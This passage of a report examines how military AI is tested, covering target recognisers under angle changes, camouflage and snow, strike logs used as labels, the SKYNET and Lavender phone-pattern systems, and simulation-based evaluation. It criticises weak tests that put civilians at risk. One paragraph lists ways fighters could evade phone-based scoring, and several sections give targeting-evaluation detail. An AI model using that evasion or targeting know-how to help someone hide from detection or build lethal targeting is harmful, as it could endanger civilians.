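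This seems to have happened because the network learned to treat the angle as a clue. In training, images from the second angle had always shown one of the 30 well-documented types, so the network assigned about 90 percent of the images of the other 10 types to one of those 30. The officer would see the name of a familiar vehicle, with nothing to suggest that the library had a gap. An overall score would hide the problem too, since the network still got 69 percent right on the 30 types at that angle.

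Adding more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. Accuracy depended mainly on how far an image's angle was from the nearest angle in the training set. It averaged 57 percent at 15 degrees, 39 percent at 30 and 26 percent at 45. Shaya therefore suggests a rule that does not require a better network. Because the angle of each new image is known, the software can compare it with the angle of the nearest reference image of each candidate vehicle and pass the case to an analyst when the difference is large. The rule is sensible, but Shaya did not measure how many errors it would prevent or how many extra cases analysts would have to review.

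### Camouflage and snow

Few tests use real camouflage because images of it are rare. For *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, working mainly at the Dutch defence research organisation TNO, collected 303 photographs from the web of seven types of military vehicle under branches, netting or special camouflage covers. They had trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncovered vehicles. They measured its performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both whether the detector names each vehicle correctly and how accurately it places a box around it. The detector scored 86.6 on uncovered vehicles of the same seven types and 56.8 on the camouflaged ones.

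Branches lowered the score most, to 54.1, and netting lowered it to 60.4. The special covers, which change the surface of a vehicle but leave its outline mostly intact, lowered it to 75.4, though only four vehicle types appeared under them. Laying black bars over the training photographs, so that the detector had to work from part of a vehicle, raised the overall score to 62.6, and adding generated images of camouflage raised it to 69.9. Neither remedy lowered the score on uncovered vehicles by more than the normal variation between training runs, but both left the overall score well below the original 86.6.

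These results probably understate what camouflage can do. Most of the photographs are close-ups taken from the ground in which the vehicle is easy to see, and the detector's difficulty was telling one tracked vehicle from another. A drone at 3,000 metres first has to find the vehicle. The photographs also have a selection effect that a larger collection would not fix. Somebody had to notice each vehicle to photograph and label it, so test sets exclude any tank camouflaged well enough to fool everyone.

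The best-known figures for a recogniser in military service come from a 2024 Bloomberg report on Maven and are mostly quoted second-hand. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. DailyAI's *Modern battlefields have become a breeding ground for experimental AI weaponry* gives the same figures specifically for tanks, and adds that Maven's rate fell to 30 percent in snow. A likely explanation, given in the first article, is that much of the training data came from deserts.

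Neither account gives the number of images, which matters most for the result in snow. If Maven had got six of 20 snowy images right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. Neither account gives the false positive rate, so it is unclear how many of Maven's marks were wrong. It is also unclear whether the soldiers and the software judged the same images.

The figures are also out of date. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays an accuracy of about 80 percent from the project's first combat trial, but that was for people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, so the later 60 percent is not evidence of a decline. Maven has changed a great deal since 2024. GZERO Media (2026), citing the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, puts its capacity at 5,000 targets a day, up from about 1,000 before it included language models. Officers would need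 to test the current version in snow to know how well it performs there.

### Strike records as labels

An army's wartime strike log is a convenient but unreliable source of labels. Each entry records a place, a time and a judgment about what was there, but that judgment often repeats what the planners believed before the strike.

A rule can cause this. Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the New York Times in 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. In 2016 the Director of National Intelligence denied that the government did this. If an army does follow such a rule, its log records the killing of every unidentified man as a correct decision, so it cannot contain the errors that a tester most needs to find.

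Records can also miss civilian deaths when nobody investigates at the site of a strike. For *The Uncounted*, a 2017 investigation for the New York Times Magazine, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq after the armed group Islamic State had lost the area. For a systematic sample, they identified 103 strikes in three areas and compared what they found on the ground with the records of the American-led coalition. They found that about one in five coalition strikes had killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in about one of every 157 of its strikes in Iraq, so the rate they found was 31 times the official one.

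With 103 strikes in the sample, chance could move the one-in-five figure by about eight percentage points either way, which makes little difference to the gap. The choice of areas is a stronger objection. All three had been under Islamic State control, and strikes elsewhere in Iraq may have killed civilians less often. That could explain part of the 31-fold gap, but hardly all of it.

Khan and Gopal found no sign of an Islamic State target near about half of the strikes that killed civilians. In the other half, the target may have been labelled correctly, because a family can die next to a real command post. Suppose a developer trains a recogniser of military buildings on a log of 1,000 strikes with the same rates. The log would list civilian deaths in about six strikes, although 200 had killed civilians, and investigators would have found nothing military at around 100 of its "military buildings".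 The recogniser would learn to mark similar buildings as military. Testers who scored it against the same log would count those marks as correct, because the labels would contain the same errors.

The log also contains only places that somebody decided to hit, a gap that better investigation of strikes cannot fill. It omits headquarters that the army never found and clinics that analysts rightly left alone, so a tester cannot use it to work out what share of headquarters the system would miss or what share of clinics it would mark. To estimate those shares, investigators would have to visit a random sample of all the buildings in an area, struck or not. Khan and Gopal's survey shows that they could visit at least the struck buildings, but only after the fighting has moved on, when the occupants may have fled and taken the radios with them.

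### Repeated tests and new tricks

Despite these faults, recorded data allow a more controlled comparison of recognisers than a field trial can. Testers can run two recognisers on the same 2,000 images, then run a third on them a year later. In a field trial, the light, crews and weather change between runs.

This makes recorded data the natural choice for checking an updated model, which testers call regression testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the rapid pace of changes to AI systems among the reasons that a particular test's result is hard to generalise. Suppose the old version labelled 1,700 of the 2,000 images correctly and the new one labels 1,740 correctly. The total has improved by 40, but the new version may have corrected 70 old mistakes and made 30 new ones. If most of the new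 mistakes are ambulances labelled as military trucks, the army should keep the old version despite its lower total.

The comparison needs the same images each time, which conflicts with keeping them secret. It is practical to keep two collections. Evaluators can use a fixed one that everyone may know to catch anything an update has broken, and a secret one that they refresh to estimate how well the system works.

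Neither collection can contain a trick first used after the recordings were made. Older tricks that worked may be mislabelled. If an analyst mistook an inflatable tank for a real one and labelled it "tank", a recogniser that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. The people in the recordings were also not trying to fool the system being tested, because it did not yet exist.

Lincoln Laboratory advises evaluators to add data on threats that were absent from both training and testing, and to accept lower scores as these threats differ more from the original data. This is good advice, but someone still has to obtain images of each new threat, either by waiting for the enemy to use it or by thinking of it first and staging it.

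## Patterns drawn from intelligence

A camera cannot show that a man belongs to an armed group, so armies try to identify members by how people behave over time, mostly through their phones. A phone company's records show which masts a phone connected to, which numbers it called and when it was switched off. Analysts can use these records to piece together a person's pattern of life without listening to any calls.

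A model then finds new suspects by comparing phone records. Analysts start with a list of phones that they believe belong to members. Software reduces each phone's records to numbers, such as calls per day, towns visited per week and nights away from home. The model learns which combinations are common on the list and rare elsewhere, and scores every other phone in the region by how well it fits them. An officer picks a threshold, and the system marks everyone whose phone scores above it.

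Developers test the model as they would a target recogniser, using known members whose data was kept out of training and ordinary people. A tester can inspect a tank to confirm what it is, but a person is usually labelled a "known member" because somebody has concluded this from the same kind of intelligence the model uses.

### How a test can go in a circle

Suppose an agency names 100 members of an armed group, mainly because their phones often called a certain garage. Developers train a model on 80 of them and hold back 20 for testing. The model learns that members call the garage, so it finds all 20. It then marks 500 new people who call the garage. An analyst looks some of them up and reads in their files that they are in contact with a known meeting place, which is the garage. The training examples, the test and the analyst's check agree because they all rely on calls to the garage,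 and nobody has found out whether the callers are planning attacks or are ordinary customers.

This is the same mistake as scoring a system against the membership list it was built from, but it is harder to notice because a different office may have done each of the three steps. Testing the pattern requires evidence from an independent source. For example, soldiers might later capture the group's payroll. If 450 of the 500 people are on it, the pattern works, but if only 30 are, the pattern mostly picks out people who use a popular garage.

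### SKYNET

The most detailed public record of such a test is NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency was looking for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders in Pakistan. It had seven known examples, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. Its analysts measured 80 features of these phones' calls and movements, then searched for similar behaviour among about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan.

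The first model averaged the couriers' features into one profile and scored each phone by its closeness to that profile. The second was a random forest, which scores each phone by combining the votes of many decision trees. To test each model, the team left out one courier at a time, trained on the other six, and compared the score of the one left out with the scores of random phones. The forest's test used about 100,000 random phones. The team assumed that all the random phones belonged to innocent people. It then set the score threshold low enough to catch half of the couriers and recorded what share of the random phones also passed.

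| Model | False-alarm rate when half the couriers are missed | The same rate applied to 55 million phones | Phones in the top 500 that were already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average profile | 20% | 11,000,000 | not given |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

Even the lowest false positive rate gives poor precision, because couriers are rare. The slides contain no estimate of their number, but if there were 100, the best model would find about 50 of them along with 4,400 other phones. About one in 90 of the phones it marked would belong to a courier. At a false positive rate of 0.18 percent, about one in 2,000 would.

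The rates are also very uncertain. If a model finds four of seven couriers, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 90 percent. The false-alarm rate is uncertain too, even though the team measured it on 100,000 phones, because a threshold that catches half of seven couriers sits at roughly the score of the middle one. The figure of 0.18 percent therefore means that about 180 random phones scored higher than that one courier, and a slightly different courier could have made the figure several times higher or lower.

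A second measure in the slides, the mean reciprocal rank, shows how unstable such results are. It is the average of one divided by each courier's place in the list, so couriers at the very top raise it most. When the team added the extra examples, the false-alarm rate improved more than twentyfold, but the mean reciprocal rank got worse, from 1/9.9 to 1/14. With only seven couriers, both changes can result from a few couriers moving up or down the list.

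To find the extra examples, the team searched the agency's reports for the word "courier" and the code of one of its offices, took the mobile numbers it found, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. It therefore chose them partly for the kind of behaviour the model was measuring. Some of the numbers may well have belonged to couriers, but a mention in a report and unusual travel don't establish that.

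Error rates also depend on the choice of innocent phones. In early experiments, the average profile had error rates of 10 to 20 percent. It did much worse when the team compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region, which are the phones it would have to distinguish from couriers' phones in practice.

The best-known criticism came from Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reports that he told Ars Technica the agency's assessment was worthless if it had trained and tested the model on the same records. The agency did hold out each of the seven couriers, so the objection doesn't apply to them, but it may still apply to the ordinary phones. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, the agency gave the model all of the normal patterns before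 testing whether it could find the missing courier. A random forest can memorise that a particular phone is ordinary, in which case its false-alarm rate on unseen phones would be higher than 0.18 percent. The team ran the model on all 55 million phones, so it could have checked this just by counting how many passed the threshold, but the slides don't include that count.

Ball told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative. That seems right, and a better algorithm would not have fixed the problem.

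### The confirmation and the journalist

The agency's main evidence that the model worked outside the test was that 21 of the 500 top-scoring phones were already under surveillance. Random selection would have produced 0.64 on average, so the model did far better than chance. But the agency already suspected these phones, so the result measures the model's agreement with earlier suspicion. Not all of them were suspected of belonging to couriers, either. According to The Intercept (2015), the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone labelled only "Sikh Extremist". The slides do not establish who used the other 479 phones.

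The analysts chose to display Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as their example. He had the highest score of anyone travelling between Peshawar and Lahore. His slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and lists Al Jazeera as his employer. Zaidan denied being a member. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and reported on the Taliban for years, so he travelled and made calls much as a courier would. He already had a watch-list number, which suggests that the agency suspected him before the model scored him. Anyone who treated that number as confirmation would have counted him as a success for the model.

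Nobody outside the government knows what happened to the people SKYNET marked. The slides contain no decision to strike anyone, although some coverage linked the false alarms to drone strikes. The agency declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how the program was used. A second set of slides, in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describes a "human in the loop" who evaluates travel reports and sets priorities. A security researcher told SC Magazine that the algorithm was more likely advisory. If analysts read only the top 500 names, the figure of 99,000 counts marks that nobody acted on. The former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was not describing this program's output.

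### Lavender

Reports about Israel's Lavender system link such scores directly to air strikes. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. The number of people marked, the accuracy figure and the time spent on reviews all come from the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

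The evidence about the method is firmer. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a presentation from February 2023 in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, explained a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool with the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers label some people as members and leave everyone else unlabelled. The model then looks for unlabelled people who resemble the labelled ones.

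The unlabelled group contains both civilians and undiscovered members. When the model marks someone in it, testers cannot tell from the training data whether the mark is a false positive or a discovery the agency hoped for. Somebody has to investigate the marked people to find out.

According to Abraham's sources, in a passage of his report that iSideWith reproduces, intelligence personnel manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found the selections 90 percent accurate. The army then gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists, about two weeks into the war. Checking a random sample of marked people is the right way to measure precision, and better than anything in the SKYNET slides. If the sample held 300 people, sampling error alone could put the true error rate anywhere from about 7 to 14 percent. For 37,000 marked people, that is about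 2,600 to 5,150 wrong marks, with 3,700 as the central figure.

The checkers behind the 90 percent accuracy figure were reportedly judging whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, which also governed Gaza. A clerk or a teacher could be affiliated with Hamas without having any part in the fighting, and would be a civilian under the ICRC's standard of a continuous combat function. Suppose that 270 of 300 sampled people were affiliated with Hamas, and 90 of those 270 did only civilian work. The check would yield 90 percent accuracy, while only 60 percent of the sample were fighters. Nobody has published the real split between fighters and civilians.

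What the checkers looked at also matters. If they opened the same surveillance files that had produced the training labels, they would have repeated the garage analyst's mistake. If they used prisoners' statements or observation of each person, the 90 percent would mean much more. The percentage alone doesn't show which evidence they used, so a test report has to state the evidence behind each judgement.

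### Twenty seconds

One of the officers told Abraham that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the person was male. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

Checking a person's sex adds some information, but not much. Suppose that 10 percent of the marks are wrong and half of those fall on women. Removing the women would raise precision from 90 to about 95 percent. If most of the wrong marks fall on men, the check barely improves precision, because it cannot distinguish a fighter from his brother. A reviewer who had time to look for a weapon, a uniform or a second source could do better, at least where automation bias did not lead him to approve the mark without scrutiny.

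The Israeli military disputes this account. In a reply carried by The Conversation, it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and described Lavender as "simply a database". It told the press that the database's purpose is "to cross-reference intelligence sources". The military also says the output is only advisory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

The denial is hard to reconcile with an officer's public talk about a tool for finding new terrorists, unless that tool and Lavender are separate. The claim about advice is harder to assess. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully verify the reported claims without access to the systems. Both accounts could be partly true, since written rules may require a full review that officers under pressure skip. In either case, the important figure is the precision of the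 targets that remain after the analysts' review, and the military has not published it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, describes Lavender's output as algorithm-informed suppositions about who is a member. That description would fit either a database with scores in it or an AI system.

The London Review of Books quotes one soldier on why he preferred the machine: "I have much more trust in a statistical mechanism." He may have been right that his colleagues were worse, but only a comparison between them and the machine on the same cases could show it.

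### Phones that change hands

A system that scores phones can single out a person only if someone knows who is carrying the phone. Human Rights Watch points out that people in a war often change numbers and devices, so a phone is a poor proxy for a person. One of Abraham's sources, quoted by Common Dreams, said that most of the mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The Philadelphia Inquirer also mentions people who shared a militant's name or had inherited his number.

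These errors grow as the file ages. Suppose that 90 percent of the marked phones belonged to fighters when the agency compiled its list, and that 3 percent of phones change hands each month. After six months, 83 percent still have their original owners. If none of the new owners is a fighter, precision has fallen to 75 percent, although the model has made no new mistakes about the original patterns.

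Testers can measure how quickly phones change hands separately from the model. They can take a sample of phones whose owners they know and find out who has each one after one month and after three months. The officer could then use the results to set an expiry date for the list. The NSA's second set of slides includes a step in which analysts check for shared handsets, so the agency at least knew of the problem. It also treated frequent swapping of handsets as suspicious, which would flag both careful couriers and families who share one working phone.

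### Fighters with ordinary routines

Members of an armed group can stay below the threshold if they learn what raises a score. For example, a fighter can stop swapping SIM cards every week. He can carry messages by hand and leave his phone at home for his wife to use, so that its records suggest he spends his evenings there. He could also sell his old SIM card to a stranger, which would attach his history to the wrong person.

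A test on known members will usually understate the share of members a system misses, because the members an agency has found tend to be the careless ones, in both the training and test sets. A set of photographs similarly leaves out the best-camouflaged tanks. Even among known couriers, SKYNET missed half. The miss rate was probably higher among couriers the agency had never suspected, and no way of dividing the seven known couriers into training and test sets could have measured it.

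An enemy can change some habits more easily than others. A courier can easily change phones or switch to texts, but he has to travel, because his job is to carry messages between cities. To see how much a model relies on habits that are easy to change, testers can remove every feature that an enemy could change within a week, retrain the model, and measure how much detection remains. If the detection rate drops from 80 percent to 15 percent, the system depends on the enemy not knowing how it works, and the army should expect the enemy to find out.

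Fighters do not always adapt well. According to letters reported by The Intercept, bin Laden worried in 2010 that someone might be monitoring journalists, especially Zaidan, or might hide a tracking chip in their belongings. The CIA found bin Laden the next year with the help of his courier's calling patterns.

### Civilians with unusual routines

Zaidan's case is typical of an error that random samples almost never reveal. In *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015), the Committee to Protect Journalists objected that the behaviour in his file appeared to be the normal work of a journalist keeping in touch with sources. Ambulance drivers, aid workers and money changers may also meet fighters, travel at odd hours and visit the same few addresses.

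If Pakistan had 100 journalists who regularly met militants, a random sample of 100,000 of the country's 55 million phones would include, on average, 0.18 of those journalists' phones. The false-alarm test therefore probably included none, and its rate of 0.008 percent is little evidence about how the model treats people like Zaidan. The model could mark all 100 journalists without noticeably changing that rate.

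The remedy is to find such people and test the system on them as a separate group. Testing it on sixty reporters and medics whose work has been verified would reveal more about this error than testing it on another million random phones. Assembling the group is difficult because the tester needs independent proof that each person is a civilian. An agency may also be reluctant to build a file of innocent journalists, who would have good reason to object.

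If analysts define group membership too broadly, they can put civilians into the training data. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups and detained people for belonging to them. If analysts used such a broad definition to choose a model's training examples, the model would learn to identify other human rights workers as members. A test using the same definition would count each one it flagged as a correct identification.

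### When everyone moves

On October 13, 2023, Israel ordered all residents of northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave. A pattern that analysts had drawn from peacetime behavior then fit almost no one. Human Rights Watch cites a book by the commander of Unit 8200 in which repeatedly changing phones or addresses could make a person more suspect. Within days of the order, civilians had to move, many more than once, and share whatever phones they could still charge.

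Wartime changes in behavior can make a pattern useless as evidence. Suppose that, before the war, 20 percent of fighters and 2 percent of civilians changed address twice in a month. Moving twice then multiplied the odds that someone was a fighter by ten. If 80 percent of both groups now move twice, the pattern no longer helps distinguish fighters from civilians. Without retraining, a model will still add the old points to the scores of most of the population.

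Missing data are just as easy to misread. The Israeli military also used phone locations to monitor the evacuation across 620 blocks of Gaza, and officers told journalists that the data informed which weapons they would use where. But Israel had cut the power and fighting had damaged the phone network, so a family whose phone had died would look the same in the data as a family that had left. Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be data from this system online, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census.

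Splitting the data by date, with October as the test month, would expose part of the problem. But testers would need to establish people's status after the displacement, and few investigators can work in a city under bombardment. Until that is done, testers can report only that the old error rates no longer apply. The army could suspend the scores or use them only to decide whom to examine more closely.

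### Thresholds under pressure

Turning scores into a target list requires a threshold, and Human Rights Watch reports that Israeli officers chose the one for Lavender. A commander who has run out of targets can get more by lowering the threshold. Fortune (2024) relays Abraham's account that the army had earlier reserved this kind of targeting for senior operatives and required a thorough assessment of each, but included low-ranking members after October 7.

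A commander considering a lower threshold should ask how many of the people it adds are fighters, because the overall precision understates the error rate among them. Suppose a strict threshold marks 10,000 people, of whom 9,500 are fighters, a precision of 95 percent. A lower one marks 20,000, of whom 17,000 are fighters, a precision of 85 percent. The 10,000 people added include only 7,500 fighters, so one in four of them is a civilian.

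The reported check of several hundred people covers only the threshold and definition in force when personnel drew the sample. If officers later changed either, the 90 percent figure does not apply to the names added by the change. Each change therefore needs its own check on a new sample of the people it adds.

### What a pattern can support

Patterns are much more useful for deciding where to look than for deciding whom to attack. An agency that can closely watch only 500 phones has to choose them somehow, and SKYNET's best list contained 33 times as many phones already of interest as a random list would have. Even if most of the 500 phones belonged to innocent people, watching them would waste analysts' time and invade those people's privacy. That harm is real, but it can stop when someone notices the mistake, whereas a bombing cannot be undone.

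The hunt for bin Laden shows this use working well. Patterns in phone calls helped the CIA track a courier, who led it to a house. The patterns gave the agency a place to investigate, and the agency could then test its suspicion by collecting more intelligence.

Confirmation has to be independent of the phone records. A recording of a man giving orders to a mortar team would count, as would a witness who had never talked to the agency's usual informants. The evidence also has to bear on the legal question, because proof that someone attends Hamas meetings does not show that he fights.

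An agency can test its confirmation process by hiding from reviewers which people the system marked. It could give them 200 files on marked people and 200 on unmarked people from the same streets, shuffled together and with the phone records removed. If the reviewers judged 180 of the marked people and 10 of the others to be fighters, the marks would have real support. If the second number were 120 instead of 10, the reviewers would be confirming most people, marked or not.

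## Simulation and synthetic data

Simulation can generate scenes that archives are unlikely to contain and that nobody would stage with real patients, such as a rocket launcher parked beside a working clinic in falling snow. Testers can produce each scene thousands of times, from every angle. Simulation also removes the labelling problem that spoils tests on phone records, because the testers decide who in a simulated town is a fighter. However, they have to show that the simulated town is enough like a real one for the results to carry over.

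Armed forces use simulation to generate individual sensor images for target recognisers, build virtual battlefields that feed a whole decision-support system, and run exercises in which real soldiers work alongside simulated forces. A simulator that is good enough for one of these jobs may be useless for another.

### Generated images

Software can simulate a radar image of a tank by placing a three-dimensional model of the tank on model ground and calculating how radar waves would bounce off both. Developers use such images to train recognisers when real images are scarce. Testers can also use them to try a recogniser in conditions nobody has recorded, though *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) found much less research on this use than on training.

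The training studies still help a tester. If a recogniser trained only on simulated images fails on real ones, the two kinds of image must differ in a way that affects the recogniser.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a data set, SAMPLE, for studying this difference. It contains about 1,300 pairs of radar images, according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024). One image in each pair is a real measurement, mostly or wholly from the MSTAR collection, and the other is a simulation of the same type of vehicle from the same angle. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how the data set's makers adjusted the doors, hatches and equipment on each computer model until they matched photographs from the original measurements. The makers had to check details as small as about 3 centimetres, the wavelength of the radar.

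The simulation could not reproduce every detail of the real scenes. Its ground is flat, evenly rough and free of rocks and plants, and its vehicles have no dents or dirt. A network trained only on the simulated images did much worse on real images than one trained on real images.

Other researchers later raised that score to almost 95 percent. However, *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) reports that the results fell to 66 percent in a slightly less favourable setting. SAMPLE is unusually easy because its pairs cover only 70 of the 360 degrees around a vehicle, and its makers shifted each real image so that the vehicle sat exactly where it did in the simulated one. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls this alignment unrealistic because it requires a simulated image of the same target from the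 same angle, which an army does not have when it is looking at an unidentified vehicle.

Camus and colleagues worked under conditions closer to those of wartime. They generated images with two simulators, using vehicle models from the internet that they did not adjust to match the real vehicles. Recognisers trained on images from the first simulator correctly identified 80.6 percent of real MSTAR images, compared with 86.4 percent for those trained on images from the second and 87.9 percent for those trained on both. The simulators shared the same vehicle models and much of the same physics, but differed mainly in how they found radar echoes. One searches for standard shapes such as plates and corners, while the other traces rays. The researchers found it difficult to tell the simulated images from real ones by eye, so a realistic appearance is weak evidence that a simulator is accurate.

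How the ground is simulated matters even more. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) ran the ray-tracing simulator without the waves that bounce between the vehicle and the ground. Accuracy on real images was 77.9 percent, compared with 86.4 percent for the best of nine simulated rough grounds.

The same experiments show that a simulated test can overstate accuracy. A pool of five recognisers trained on all nine grounds scored 87 percent on real images, while recognisers trained in the same way averaged 93.6 percent on simulated ones. A tester with only the simulated images would have expected about half as many errors as the recognisers made on real ones. This gap remained although the researchers had altered the simulated test images with small changes computed to mislead a recogniser, as a substitute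 for the difference between simulation and reality.

The simulated test correctly identified the better way to train but exaggerated its advantage. On simulated ground unlike their training ground, recognisers trained on a single ground scored about 4 points lower than those trained on all nine. On real images, they averaged 84.9 percent, against 86.5 percent for individual recognisers trained on all nine. But the ground in MSTAR varies little, and a test on varied real ground might have shown a larger margin.

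There is a similar gap with ordinary photographs. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find and name 15 types of military vehicle, then tested it on 449 real photographs. The simulated images were renderings of 3D vehicle models. The scores are again mean average precision.

| Training images | Score on real photographs |
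|---|---|
| 2,250 simulated | 26.6 |
| 120 real | 62.9 |
| 120 real and 2,250 simulated | 77.8 |
| 360 real | 83.1 |
| 360 real and 2,250 simulated | 87.9 |

A detector trained only on simulated images performed poorly, but adding simulated images to 120 real photographs raised the score by about 15 points. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that a detector trained only on simulated images may learn to recognise flaws in those images, and that a few real photographs correct this. A test that used only simulated images would have the same flaws, so relying on them would raise a detector's score.

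### Checking an image simulator

The most direct check is to run one fixed recogniser on real images and on simulated copies of the same scenes. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) sets up this comparison for cars, using real video frames, synthetic frames from an identical camera path, and three fixed systems that estimate the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines.

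Testers need to compare the result on each real image with the result on its simulated copy. Suppose a recogniser gets 90 of 100 real images right and 90 of the 100 simulated copies. If it fails on the same ten scenes in both sets, the simulator reproduces whatever makes those scenes hard. If it fails on ten different scenes, the matching totals are a coincidence, and testers cannot use the simulator to find out which conditions cause errors.

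A simulator that passes this check allows experiments that are nearly impossible outdoors. Maven's reported fall to 30 percent in snow could have come from the snow, the light or the types of tank in those images. A tester can render the same tanks from the same angles and add only the snow. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe a study in which simulated tests of object detectors reproduced many of the trends seen in real tests, but they warn that such conclusions depend on how faithful the simulation is. Testers who have checked a simulator in a dry field still need to check it in snow.

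### Virtual battlefields and digital twins

Testing a decision-support system requires a simulated flow of intelligence. For example, testers might create a simulated town of 2,000 buildings and put enemy headquarters in 30 of them. Models of drones, radios and informants then produce reports, some late and some wrong, in the same format as real reports. The system ranks targets based on these reports. The testers record how many headquarters it finds, how many homes it marks as targets and how long it takes.

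Testers can check the parts of this simulation separately, for instance by comparing the simulated radio's lost messages with the logs of a real one. Even if each part passes, the whole simulation can still be wrong, because a small error in the drone model may change which reports an informant's tip appears to confirm. The testers therefore also need to simulate a whole exercise and compare the result with the recorded outcome. If developers adjust the simulator until it reproduces that exercise, they need to test it on another one, just as they would test an image recogniser on images that were not used to train it. It is even better to record the simulator's prediction before the exercise takes place.

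A digital twin is a software model of a system that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. If a drone gets a new camera, engineers add it to the twin, and testers can rerun old missions overnight. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, lists the use of digital twins among the leading practices in product development. It found that the Pentagon's test policies largely omitted these practices for the two types of programme that account for most of its spending on weapons. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

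Digital twins can help with GAO's main concern, which is that weapons arrive late. They help less with deception, because a perfect twin of a drone contains no information about the people the drone will film. Even with a maintained, validated model of its own equipment, the army would have only a rough guess about everyone else.

### Many simulated runs and a few live ones

Live runs cost much more than simulated ones, so testers would like to use many simulated runs and correct the results with a few live ones. This is called multi-fidelity testing, where fidelity means how accurately a test represents the system and its surroundings. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with software that detects people and vehicles in drone video, follows them from frame to frame and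 plots them on a map.

The tests for detecting people use the original video and two blurred versions of it. The tests for detecting vehicles use one drone with a low-resolution camera and another with a better one. The software's performance is also compared between video-game scenes and combat footage. Even the cheaper tests can show what to examine in a live trial. In one test, most of the missed and misplaced detections were near the edges of the picture, so a sensible live trial would include vehicles crossing the edge.

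Seif and colleagues call for statistical methods to combine such results, but their example does not go as far as combining them into one estimate. A simple method needs some live runs that repeat simulated ones under the same conditions:

estimated live success = average of all simulated runs + average of (live − simulated) over the paired runs

Suppose the software finds the vehicle in 90 percent of 10,000 simulated runs, and testers repeat 50 of those runs with real drones. In these 50 runs, the software finds 45 vehicles in simulation and 40 live, a difference of 10 percentage points. Subtracting this from 90 percent gives an estimate of 80 percent. The live runs alone would give the same estimate, so adding the simulated runs helps only if it reduces the margin of error, which depends on how often the paired runs disagree.

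| Paired runs that disagree (invented) | Standard error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 4.3 points |
| 15 of 50 | 7.6 points |
| Live runs only, no simulator | 5.7 points |

If the simulator and the real system disagree in five of the 50 paired runs, combining the two gives an estimate as precise as nearly 90 live runs would give without a simulator. If they disagree in 15, the simulator fails on different cases from the real system, and including 10,000 simulated runs makes the estimate worse than using the live runs alone. More simulated runs would not help, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. A tester can give a poor simulator less weight, but then it contributes little.

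The correction also applies only to the conditions of the live runs. If all 50 took place over open fields, the 10-point correction may be wrong for a ruined street. Testers should therefore spread live runs across the conditions that matter, and add more where two simulators give different answers, since at least one of them must be wrong.

### Mixed exercises

A live, virtual and constructive exercise combines real people using real equipment (live), real people operating simulated equipment (virtual), and computer-controlled forces (constructive). An officer might sit at her usual workstation and receive video from one real drone, reports from four crews in flight simulators, and radar tracks of 200 computer-controlled vehicles. Testers can then give her the workload of a full war even if they can afford only one real drone.

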